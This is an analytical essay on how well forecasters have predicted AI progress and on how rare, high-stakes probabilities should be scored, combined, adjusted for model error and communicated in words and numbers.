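The benchmark forecasts were a little easier than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the starting score to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which participants had given only a 30% chance. Epoch AI found that participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so these results don't settle the dispute about long-term forecasts.

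The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a disagreement in 2025 over when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, a statistician, expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an analysis by the institute in July 2026 suggested that AI had already matched the best human forecasters on the questions tested, and in September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time.

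*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, and a 90% chance that agents would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by March 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. These successes show that very bullish forecasts can be right, but two or three are far too few to test whether events given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time.

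### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-documented misses in the other direction, where progress was slower than forecast, come from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, progress forecast to take ten months would take about fifteen. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. They were grading their own work, and the result depended on how they combined the predictions. When they weighted each prediction equally instead of averaging by category, the mean was already 75% in February. They also judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace.

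In December 2025 the group moved its forecasts later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* describes this as a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, put his own forecast at around 2030 and said his group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out. The reported delay is therefore larger than the actual change in the group's forecasts, because it compares the scenario's date with a forecast date.

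Three months later the group moved its dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New time horizon measurements were one reason. Both now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of the 5.5 months they had assumed before.

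Another reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough to change what he thought the milestone required. He had thought AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and he lowered that to one year. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By November the group expected largely automated research in 2027, after METR's findings implied a speed-up to which the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance. Reversals like these are not necessarily a fault, since forecasters who knew which way their next revision would go should already have made it. But a few months of evidence moved the dates by well over a year, so readers should treat any single date as very uncertain.

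In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI does much worse on real research work than these forecasts imply. Using internal data released by OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI can handle only much shorter tasks than that. He also finds that the task length at which OpenAI's systems succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. His analysis hardly uses data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail, so it does not directly contradict METR's finding that progress there has sped up. But it suggests that forecasters could be right about benchmarks and still wrong about how much useful work AI does.

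### Are the surprises remembered selectively?

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The failures include claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

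Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and Todd says he underestimated it too. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He thinks forecasters would have done well to assume that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

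Both reviews chose which predictions to examine after many of the outcomes were known. Prominent predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them will contain many failures. Questions fixed in advance provide safer evidence. Together, Steinhardt's contest, the persuasion tournament and the AI Digest survey asked about eleven different benchmarks and competitions. Progress was faster than most forecasters expected on seven, slower on two and about as expected on the other two.

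If misses were equally likely in either direction, at least seven out of nine would be underestimates about 9% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure implies because the questions were related. However, the largest misses were all underestimates, and that calculation doesn't account for how large the misses were.

Metaculus's record weakly supports the same conclusion. Open Philanthropy's analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. An earlier review of the site's AI questions had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. Forecasters therefore probably do tend to underestimate benchmark scores, but this does not show that every forecast about AI is too cautious.

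### Why relying on past rates works until it fails

In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. On such questions, a forecaster who learns to expect little change will usually do well.

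Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, warns that the habit of expecting slow change may not suit longer forecasts. Forecasters can correct their mistakes quickly on questions that resolve within months, but they can't practise this way on questions that take ten years. Someone who has learned from hundreds of short questions that things change slowly may not notice when that stops being true.

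A trend line also makes jumps look less likely than they are. Forecasters commonly judge their uncertainty by how far past results were from the line. If the record contains no jumps, their range will be too narrow to include one, however regularly jumps occur in similar cases. On MATH, the forecasters had only a few low scores to go on. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review suggested looking instead at other new benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, a language test on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Using those benchmarks would have justified a much wider range, although the commenter suggested this after the result was known.

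Outdated information was a simpler cause of some misses. The AI Digest survey put the companies' total revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of about 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given nearly $22 billion, removing about 40% of the error. The forecasters also underestimated growth, as the companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

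Sempere thinks new evidence can shift a forecaster's confidence among the possibilities they have considered, but can't add one they never thought of. He suspects that forecasters often miss possibilities in AI, and points out that most observers failed to predict the rise of large language models. He adds that forecasters often spend little time on each question, partly because the work pays badly, and that key terms are vague. A colleague of his knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI.

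Even so, Sempere does not recommend giving up on forecasts. He thinks alternatives such as scenario planning could be worse, because they may depend even more on knowing the shape of events in advance. He considers forecasting's performance acceptable compared with other methods people have used to anticipate the dangers of AI.

### A good record is little help with a 1% chance

Sempere gives an example of how a track record can mislead. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take 50 years on average to happen. Until it does, a forecaster who says 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%.

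How much better one forecast scores than another depends on the scoring rule. Forecasting contests use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Two common ones are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and lower is better in both.

Brier score = (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

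logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Suppose the true chance of an event is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. On average, compared with saying 1%, the mistake costs:

Brier: (0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008

logarithmic: 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

A forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 70% loses 0.01 on the Brier score and about 0.022 on the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty for this ordinary mistake is more than a hundred times the penalty for being wrong by a factor of ten about a rare event, so ranking forecasters by Brier score measures almost entirely how they do on ordinary questions. The logarithmic penalties for the two mistakes are similar in size, but a single 0% forecast for an event that then happens makes a forecaster's logarithmic score infinitely bad.

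Neither rule can identify the better forecaster quickly. Suppose two people answer the same series of independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 1%. One always says 1% and the other always says 0.1%. The table shows how often the second person will still have the better total score.

| Questions resolved | 0.1% forecaster ahead on logarithmic score | 0.1% forecaster ahead on Brier score |
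|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 20% | 20% |
| 630 | 5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 7% |

If each event has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none has happened after 100 questions, and the forecaster who said 0.1% is then ahead of the one who said 1%. With the logarithmic score, reducing the risk of picking the wrong forecaster to 5% takes about 630 questions. If the true chance were 0.1% instead, the wrong forecaster would be ahead after 630 questions about 3% of the time.

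The persuasion tournament produced 38 resolved questions in about three years. At that pace, 630 questions would take about fifty years, and most of the 38 were not about events as rare as this. Related questions would also provide less evidence than independent ones. A forecaster asked once a year whether a particular kind of jump will happen gets only one result a year.

A rare event is much more informative when it happens than when it doesn't. On average, the experts gave the gold-medal result at the Olympiad 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result favours the experts by that factor. But if people learn about an extreme jump in AI only when it happens, that evidence will arrive too late to help them prepare.

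AI forecasters could provide larger samples of rare-event forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that developers can give a system only the information that was available at some past date and then test it on what happened next. They could run hundreds of rare-event questions this way without waiting for new results. But success might not carry over to every type of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A large test could show whether floods or coups that a system gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, but it could not check forecasts of jumps in AI this way, because the past contains no extreme ones.

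## Should forecasters raise their estimates because the stakes are high?

The standard advice in decision theory is to report the probability one believes, even when the stakes are high. The chance of a jump and the harm it would do are separate inputs, and whoever decides on a precaution has to combine them. A forecaster may feel that 1% is safer to report than 0.1%, since track records can't show which is right for an extreme jump. Forecasters can have good reasons to raise a low estimate, such as a real chance that the argument behind it is wrong, but those reasons would apply just as well if the jump were harmless.

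### When a precaution is worth its cost

Take again the company that can spend $1 million on a safeguard and so avoid a $50 million loss if a jump comes next year. Without the safeguard, its expected loss is the chance of a jump, p, times $50 million. With it, the company pays $1 million whether or not the jump comes. For any cost C and avoidable loss L, the precaution is worth buying when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

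The company's threshold is therefore 1/50, or 2%. L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent, so if the precaution worked half the time, the threshold would be 4%. The rule also assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome. If a $50 million loss would bankrupt the company, it might reasonably act at a lower probability.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 1% but reports 3% to be safe. The company multiplies 3% by $50 million, gets an expected loss of $1.5 million and buys the safeguard. At 1%, the expected loss would have been $0.5 million, half the safeguard's price. The $50 million already represents how bad the jump would be, so the forecaster has counted the stakes twice. Reporting 1% and telling the company it could lose $150 million would have had the same effect.

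The forecaster usually doesn't know who will use the number. Reporting 3% instead of 1% changes decisions only for users whose thresholds lie between those figures, and by the forecaster's own estimate, those users shouldn't act. A user with a threshold of 0.5% would act in either case, and one with a threshold of 10% wouldn't act in either. Exaggerating would also worsen the forecaster's expected result under a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who thinks the company has underestimated the damage should dispute its $50 million figure instead of raising the probability.

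High stakes do justify taking weaker evidence seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Neither group had large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. High stakes can also justify funding a better estimate, which may turn out to be lower.

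Correcting a known bias is also legitimate. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores should raise their next benchmark forecast, though not necessarily their forecast of an extreme jump.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

An expert who calculates that a jump has a 0.1% chance has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

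chance of a jump = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

Suppose the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance of a jump would be 10% if it were. Then:

(0.1% × 95%) + (10% × 5%) = 0.095% + 0.5% ≈ 0.6%

About five-sixths of the result comes from the two guesses, and the rest comes from the expert's calculation. The table shows how much the result changes under other guesses.

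| Chance that the argument is wrong | Result if the risk is then 1% | Result if the risk is then 10% | Result if the risk is then 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.60% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 2.1% | 10% |

The highest result is about ninety times the lowest, and three of the nine exceed the company's 2% threshold. The adjustment is a good reason to distrust the 0.1% estimate, but it does not make 0.6% a reliable replacement.

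Retractions and statistical errors in published papers give some evidence of how often arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Small risks of error also add up. An argument with 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, has about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

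Ord and colleagues advise checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Models of AI research have no theory nearly as well tested as nuclear physics. The speed-up implied by METR's findings was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model, so a 5% chance of error looks low for arguments of this kind.

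The probability of a jump if the argument is wrong is much harder to estimate. A reasonable starting point is the estimate the forecaster would have made without the argument. The history of other technologies suggests between 0.1% and 1% a year for jumps worth a century of progress. Using 1% instead of 10% gives an adjusted estimate of 0.15%, barely above the original. A forecaster who uses 10% therefore needs a separate reason for it.

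Ord and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they considered whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from running it, and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the highest acceptable chance of disaster is about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this kind were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought nobody could justify a figure that low without further argument, but they had no estimate of their own.

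Extremely small probabilities cited in court have the same problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 1 in 10^40 that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that the reasoning behind such a number contains a mistake is far greater than the number itself.

Correcting a flaw in a safety case can also lower the risk estimate. An earlier American collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that its safety case had ignored the fact that nobody would be alive to observe that such a disaster had already destroyed their planet. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, compared with the original bound of two in a billion.

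Correcting for model error also lowers high estimates. If a forecaster's argument gives a 50% chance of largely automated AI research next year, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 10%, the adjusted estimate is 42%. A forecaster who makes this correction only when it raises the risk is indirectly letting the stakes affect the forecast.

A second argument for the same low estimate makes an error less likely if the two arguments are independent. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and the estimate of 0.6% falls to about 0.12%. Most arguments about AI progress share benchmarks, company data or assumptions about research, so a second one usually lowers the estimate by less. Forecasters should state whether their figure already allows for model error, because a cautious reader may otherwise add the same allowance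 again.

### Five forecasts and three ways to combine them

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a jump next year at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The company needs one number to compare with its threshold, and three common ways of combining the forecasts give very different results.

| Method | Combined probability | Expected loss without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | $1.0 million |
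| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | $1.8 million |
| Mean | 9.8% | $4.9 million |

The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each probability to odds (1% is 1 to 99, and 40% is 40 to 60), multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root. This gives odds of about 0.037 to 1, or a probability of 3.6%. The median is exactly at the company's threshold, while the other two estimates support buying.

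The mean is the right choice if exactly one of the forecasts is correct and each is equally likely to be. This is roughly the case when the forecasts come from incompatible models, for instance when one assumes that the feedback loop in AI research sustains itself and the others assume that it fades. The 40% forecast then has a one in five chance of being correct, and it contributes 8 of the mean's 9.8 percentage points. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%, so a company with a 4% threshold would act if it used the mean but not if it used the geometric mean.

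The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when all five people have considered much the same evidence but judge it differently. Its supporters cite two large comparisons on past questions in which it beat both the mean and the median. It also responds consistently to shared evidence. If all five learn something that multiplies their odds by ten, the geometric mean rises tenfold, while the odds implied by the simple mean rise only about fourfold. Its weakness is that it is sensitive to forecasts near zero. If one of those who said 1% had said 0.001%, the combined figure would fall from 3.6% to 0.9%, and a single forecast of 0% would make it zero.

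The median is the safest choice if some answers may be careless, mistaken or deliberately exaggerated. But it would be 2% whether the highest forecast was 6% or 90%, so it can ignore the one forecast that contained real information.

Some analysts also move the combined odds further from even, reasoning that each forecaster knew something the others didn't, so their combined evidence is stronger than any one forecaster's. For an unlikely event, this lowers the estimate. Multiplying the logarithm of the combined odds by 1.5, for example, would turn 3.6% into 0.7%. This adjustment is hard to defend when the forecasters all relied on the same few sources.

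The company should choose its method before it sees the forecasts. If it picks the mean afterwards because a jump would be terrible, it is double counting again. It should also ask the fifth forecaster how they arrived at 40%. METR's staff had seen evidence from Anthropic that outsiders could not see, and someone in that position may have a good reason to disagree with everyone else.

### When the loss has no typical size

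In the example so far, every jump causes a $50 million loss. Real losses vary, and for some kinds of disaster a few enormous cases account for most of the damage. Statisticians call the distribution of such losses fat-tailed. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, argues that when losses are fat-tailed, people learn little about their risk from the probability of a disaster.

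Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, compares two quantities that people often confuse. One is the chance that a loss exceeds some level K, multiplied by K. The other is the expected loss from all outcomes above K, including those far above it. Many fat-tailed losses follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α). A smaller α means a fatter tail, and for α above 1:

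average loss, given that it exceeds K = K × α / (α − 1)

Suppose a jump causes a loss of at least $50 million, and the $1 million safeguard would prevent the entire loss, however large.

| Size of the loss | Average loss if a jump happens | Probability at which the safeguard pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always $50 million | $50 million | 2% |
| α = 3 | $75 million | 1.3% |
| α = 2 | $100 million | 1% |
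| α = 1.5 | $150 million | 0.67% |
| α = 1.15 | $383 million | 0.26% |
| α = 1 or less | No finite average | None can be calculated |

With α at 1.5, the safeguard is worth buying even if the chance of a jump is 1%. The forecaster who inflated 1% to 3% would have led the company to the right decision by accident. But it is better to correct the size of the loss, because if the company had already worked out the average loss of $150 million, the inflated probability would raise its expected loss from $1.5 million to $4.5 million.

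The probability of an event can fall while the expected loss from it rises. If a 2% chance of losing $60 million becomes a 1% chance of losing $300 million, a forecaster will correctly report that the event is half as likely, although the expected loss has grown from $1.2 million to $3 million. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Probability Conflation* that skill at predicting such probabilities provides no information about the expected loss. They also object that words like "war" cover anything from 200 deaths to a million. "A jump in AI" likewise covers events of very different sizes.

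Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo apply the argument to pandemics in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020). They put α for pandemic deaths below 1, so no number of past pandemics would give a stable average. They also show that small errors in a growth rate can produce enormous errors in the outcome. In AI forecasting, for example, METR's fastest and slowest estimates of how quickly time horizons double lead to results that differ about 22-fold after two years.

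Taleb and his co-authors prefer to study the shape of the tail directly, as the Dutch do when they build dykes for extreme sea levels instead of average ones. The Dutch have records of past floods, but nobody has a record of the damage from extreme jumps in AI, so a forecaster would have to guess α. The table shows that moving α from 2 to 1.15 cuts the threshold almost fourfold. The argument is a good reason not to treat a single probability as a full description of the risk, but it doesn't provide a better number. Asking forecasters about several sizes of loss would help. For example, if they think a loss above $500 million is about a thirtieth as likely as one above $50 million, their answers imply an α of roughly 1.5.

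### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) took the argument further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He imagined a society whose future living standards follow a bell curve of unknown width. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for it being greater than it looks. Averaging over all possible widths gives a curve with fatter tails, on which the chance of a disaster shrinks only as a power of its size.

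In Weitzman's model, the value of each remaining unit of consumption grows exponentially as the disaster gets worse. However many observations people have, that value eventually grows faster than the disaster's probability shrinks. The society should therefore be willing to make an unlimited sacrifice now for each small, guaranteed addition to its future consumption. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

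Weitzman got a finite answer by setting a floor under consumption and tying it to the value people put on the survival of civilisation. In his example, there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would end life. By his formula, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid that risk if survival is worth 1,000 times current consumption. The figure is 33% if survival is worth 100 times current consumption and 98% if it is worth 10,000 times. The probability is 0.5% in all three cases, so the answer changes only with the value placed on survival, and no forecaster can make that judgement for society.

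Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the criticisms. Several economists pointed out that a first small sacrifice can be infinitely valuable without making a large one worthwhile. A starving person might give anything for a first piece of bread but not for the hundredth. Similarly, guaranteeing even a little consumption would rule out the worst outcomes. Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee even that much, and shows that under some assumptions the problem returns when policies only make disasters less likely.

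Millner finds a different criticism convincing. The infinite result depends on how the model values consumption close to zero, and other reasonable assumptions give finite answers that are much less sensitive to the tail. He does not think this settles how a society should value a catastrophe. He shows that adding up people's preferences can make a catastrophe count as infinitely bad for society even if no individual sees it that way.

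Weitzman did not think the theorem justified unlimited spending on every conceivable danger. He wanted people to consider case by case how much they know about the worst outcomes. He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible disasters and said climate change worried him more, though he called this raw intuition. He concluded more firmly that analysts should not set small, uncertain probabilities to zero. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5% can report 0.5% and still follow that advice.

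### Tetlock's reply

Taleb and his co-authors called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade". Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led that research, replied with Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that it was never meant to measure extreme risks. They explained that American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and chose events that looked between 10% and 90% likely.

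Tetlock and colleagues propose that analysts estimate probabilities and policymakers decide how many false alarms they will tolerate. They illustrate the proposal with hypothetical curves based roughly on past results.

| Real threats caught | False alarms by superforecasters | False alarms by ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of harmless cases that set off a warning. Choosing a row is a value judgement, and better forecasting reduces false alarms in every row. In the 99% row, though, the rate falls only from 96% to 90%. Policymakers who insist on missing almost nothing therefore gain little from better forecasters, which partly supports Taleb's position.

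Tetlock and colleagues also argue that anyone who favours precaution is relying on probabilities, whether or not they state them. Society can't prepare fully for every imaginable disaster, so people have to judge which ones are plausible. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider.

Taleb and colleagues denied that the two approaches complement each other. They asked what practical difference it would make to refine the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. That change matters under the threshold rule only to people whose threshold lies between those figures, and there may be few of them. Tetlock gave the example of better warnings in the autumn of 2019, which might have raised a president's estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A change that large would alter many more decisions.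 It would also matter when losses are fat-tailed, because a tenfold error in the probability produces a tenfold error in the expected loss if the average loss is finite.

Neither side has shown that forecasters can produce good estimates for events as rare as an extreme jump. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their training methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

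### Precaution and tiny probabilities

For some risks, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo would reverse the burden of proof and ask for "evidence of no harm". They argue that greater uncertainty makes the case for precaution clearer, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should leave the plane before take-off. They limit this argument to dangers that multiply and threaten a whole system, as infections do. An AI-driven acceleration might qualify if each improvement made the next one faster. Forecasters disagree about whether this would happen, so deciding whether to apply the principle still requires judging a probability.

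People may also want more caution because they dislike not knowing the odds. Most would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even though they have no reason to think red is less likely in the second. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. A company with this preference that sees a range of 0.1% to 20% might act as if the chance were 20%. The company is entitled to do so, but it needs the forecaster to report the whole range honestly. If the forecaster has already shifted the range upwards, the company will be more cautious than it meant to be.

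Weitzman thought his theorem might make a special rule for ambiguity unnecessary, because ordinary expected-value reasoning already leads to caution when parameters are unknown and losses have no limit. Ambiguity aversion also does not always favour precaution, because a company that delays an AI system may know as little about the losses the delay will cause as about the chance of a jump.

The threshold rule seems to give absurd results when losses are vast. A $1 million precaution against a $1 trillion loss is worth buying at any probability above one in a million. If the imagined loss is large enough, the rule seems to justify any precaution, however improbable the threat. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth more than the wallet.

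Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows of a way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This reasoning isn't enough to dismiss extreme jumps in AI, because people have proposed specific ways they could happen. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the objection to acting on tiny probabilities isn't relevant to AI, where the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That seems right for chances of 0.1% or 1%, which people routinely insure against. The objection would still apply to someone who multiplied a one-in-a-trillion chance by the value of all future generations.

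Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would stop the mugger, but it would also mean ignoring small risks that add up. Suppose a government ignores all risks below 1 in 10,000 and faces a hundred unrelated hazards, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000. It would prepare for none of them, even though the chance that at least one happens is about 0.5%. A more modest response is to give little weight to any precaution whose value depends on whether a chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, because nobody can tell the two apart.

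### What false alarms cost

The inflated 3% could make people less likely to heed the next warning. Someone who defends it because an unnecessary precaution does little harm compared with a disaster overlooks this effect. American tornado forecasters have worried for years that false alarms make people stop listening, and about 75% of the country's tornado warnings are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter compared areas of the United States with different false-alarm rates and found that tornadoes killed and injured significantly more people where recent local warnings had more often been false. But reducing false alarms has drawbacks too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters were missing more tornadoes and giving people less time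 to take shelter.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and reached a different conclusion. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. Residents didn't know the rate and overestimated how accurate warnings were. This study relied on what people said about their own behaviour, whereas the other counted deaths and injuries. Together they suggest that false alarms can do harm but do not reliably make people ignore warnings.

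Companies and governments that buy forecasts about AI are more likely than householders to keep count of false alarms, so a forecaster who exaggerates may lose more trust with them. But a false alarm doesn't prove that the forecaster exaggerated, because honest forecasters also produce many of them. If a company takes precautions whenever the chance of an event is above 2%, and a well-calibrated forecaster says 3%, the precautions will turn out to be unnecessary 97% of the time.

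Some warnings also prevent what they describe. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, a leading American health official, warned that coronavirus infections could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb and colleagues point out that he was describing what could happen if people did nothing, so grading his warning as a plain forecast would be unfair. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by giving two probabilities, such as 3% with present safeguards and 1% with the proposed ones.

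A forecaster who inflates a risk because the stakes are high may add to an error that national security officials already make. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 such officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives.

Readers who suspect exaggeration will discount forecasts, and they can't easily tell which forecasters are exaggerating. Suppose the company decides that forecasters of AI jumps usually triple their numbers, so it divides every forecast by three. When an honest forecaster reports a 5% chance, the company treats it as 1.7%, just below its threshold, and does not spend $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 million.

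## How should an uncertain probability be put into words, numbers and charts?

People attach very different numbers to words such as "likely". Experiments with climate and intelligence reports suggest that the best remedy is to print the number beside the word. Readers also need to know which event the number refers to and how good the evidence for it is. Many well-known statements about AI leave out at least one of these.

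### What readers make of "likely"

In March 1951 American intelligence officers warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that a State Department official later asked him what odds they had meant. Kent had meant about 65/35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

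Kent drew up a table that matched five phrases to probabilities, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). He wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that the table gave language a false precision. Their more practical objection, which he conceded, was that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully analysts chose their words.

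Later experiments support the practical objection. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people to read sentences adapted from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Participants estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. The IPCC uses "very likely" for chances above 90%, but a quarter of participants put it below 70%. "Very unlikely" means below 10%, but when the sentence contained no numbers, the median reading was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Half of the sentences with these two terms were double negatives, which may have added to the confusion.

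Letting people consult the IPCC's table of definitions helped only slightly. Putting the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", helped more. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell to 17%, and the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. If readers treat AI forecasts the same way, a forecaster who calls a jump "very unlikely" and means 1% will alarm them more than intended, and one who calls it "very likely" and means 95% will alarm them less than intended.

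In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment on 924 people, using the scale that American intelligence agencies use. They measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if the official range is 5% to 20% and a reader answers 1% to 15%, they share 10 of the 19 percentage points that the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53%.

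| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 32% |
| The phrase with a link to the table of definitions | 39% |
| The phrase with a pop-up definition | 40% |
| The phrase with the range in brackets | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked on it, so a glossary at the back of a report is a poor substitute for numbers in the text.

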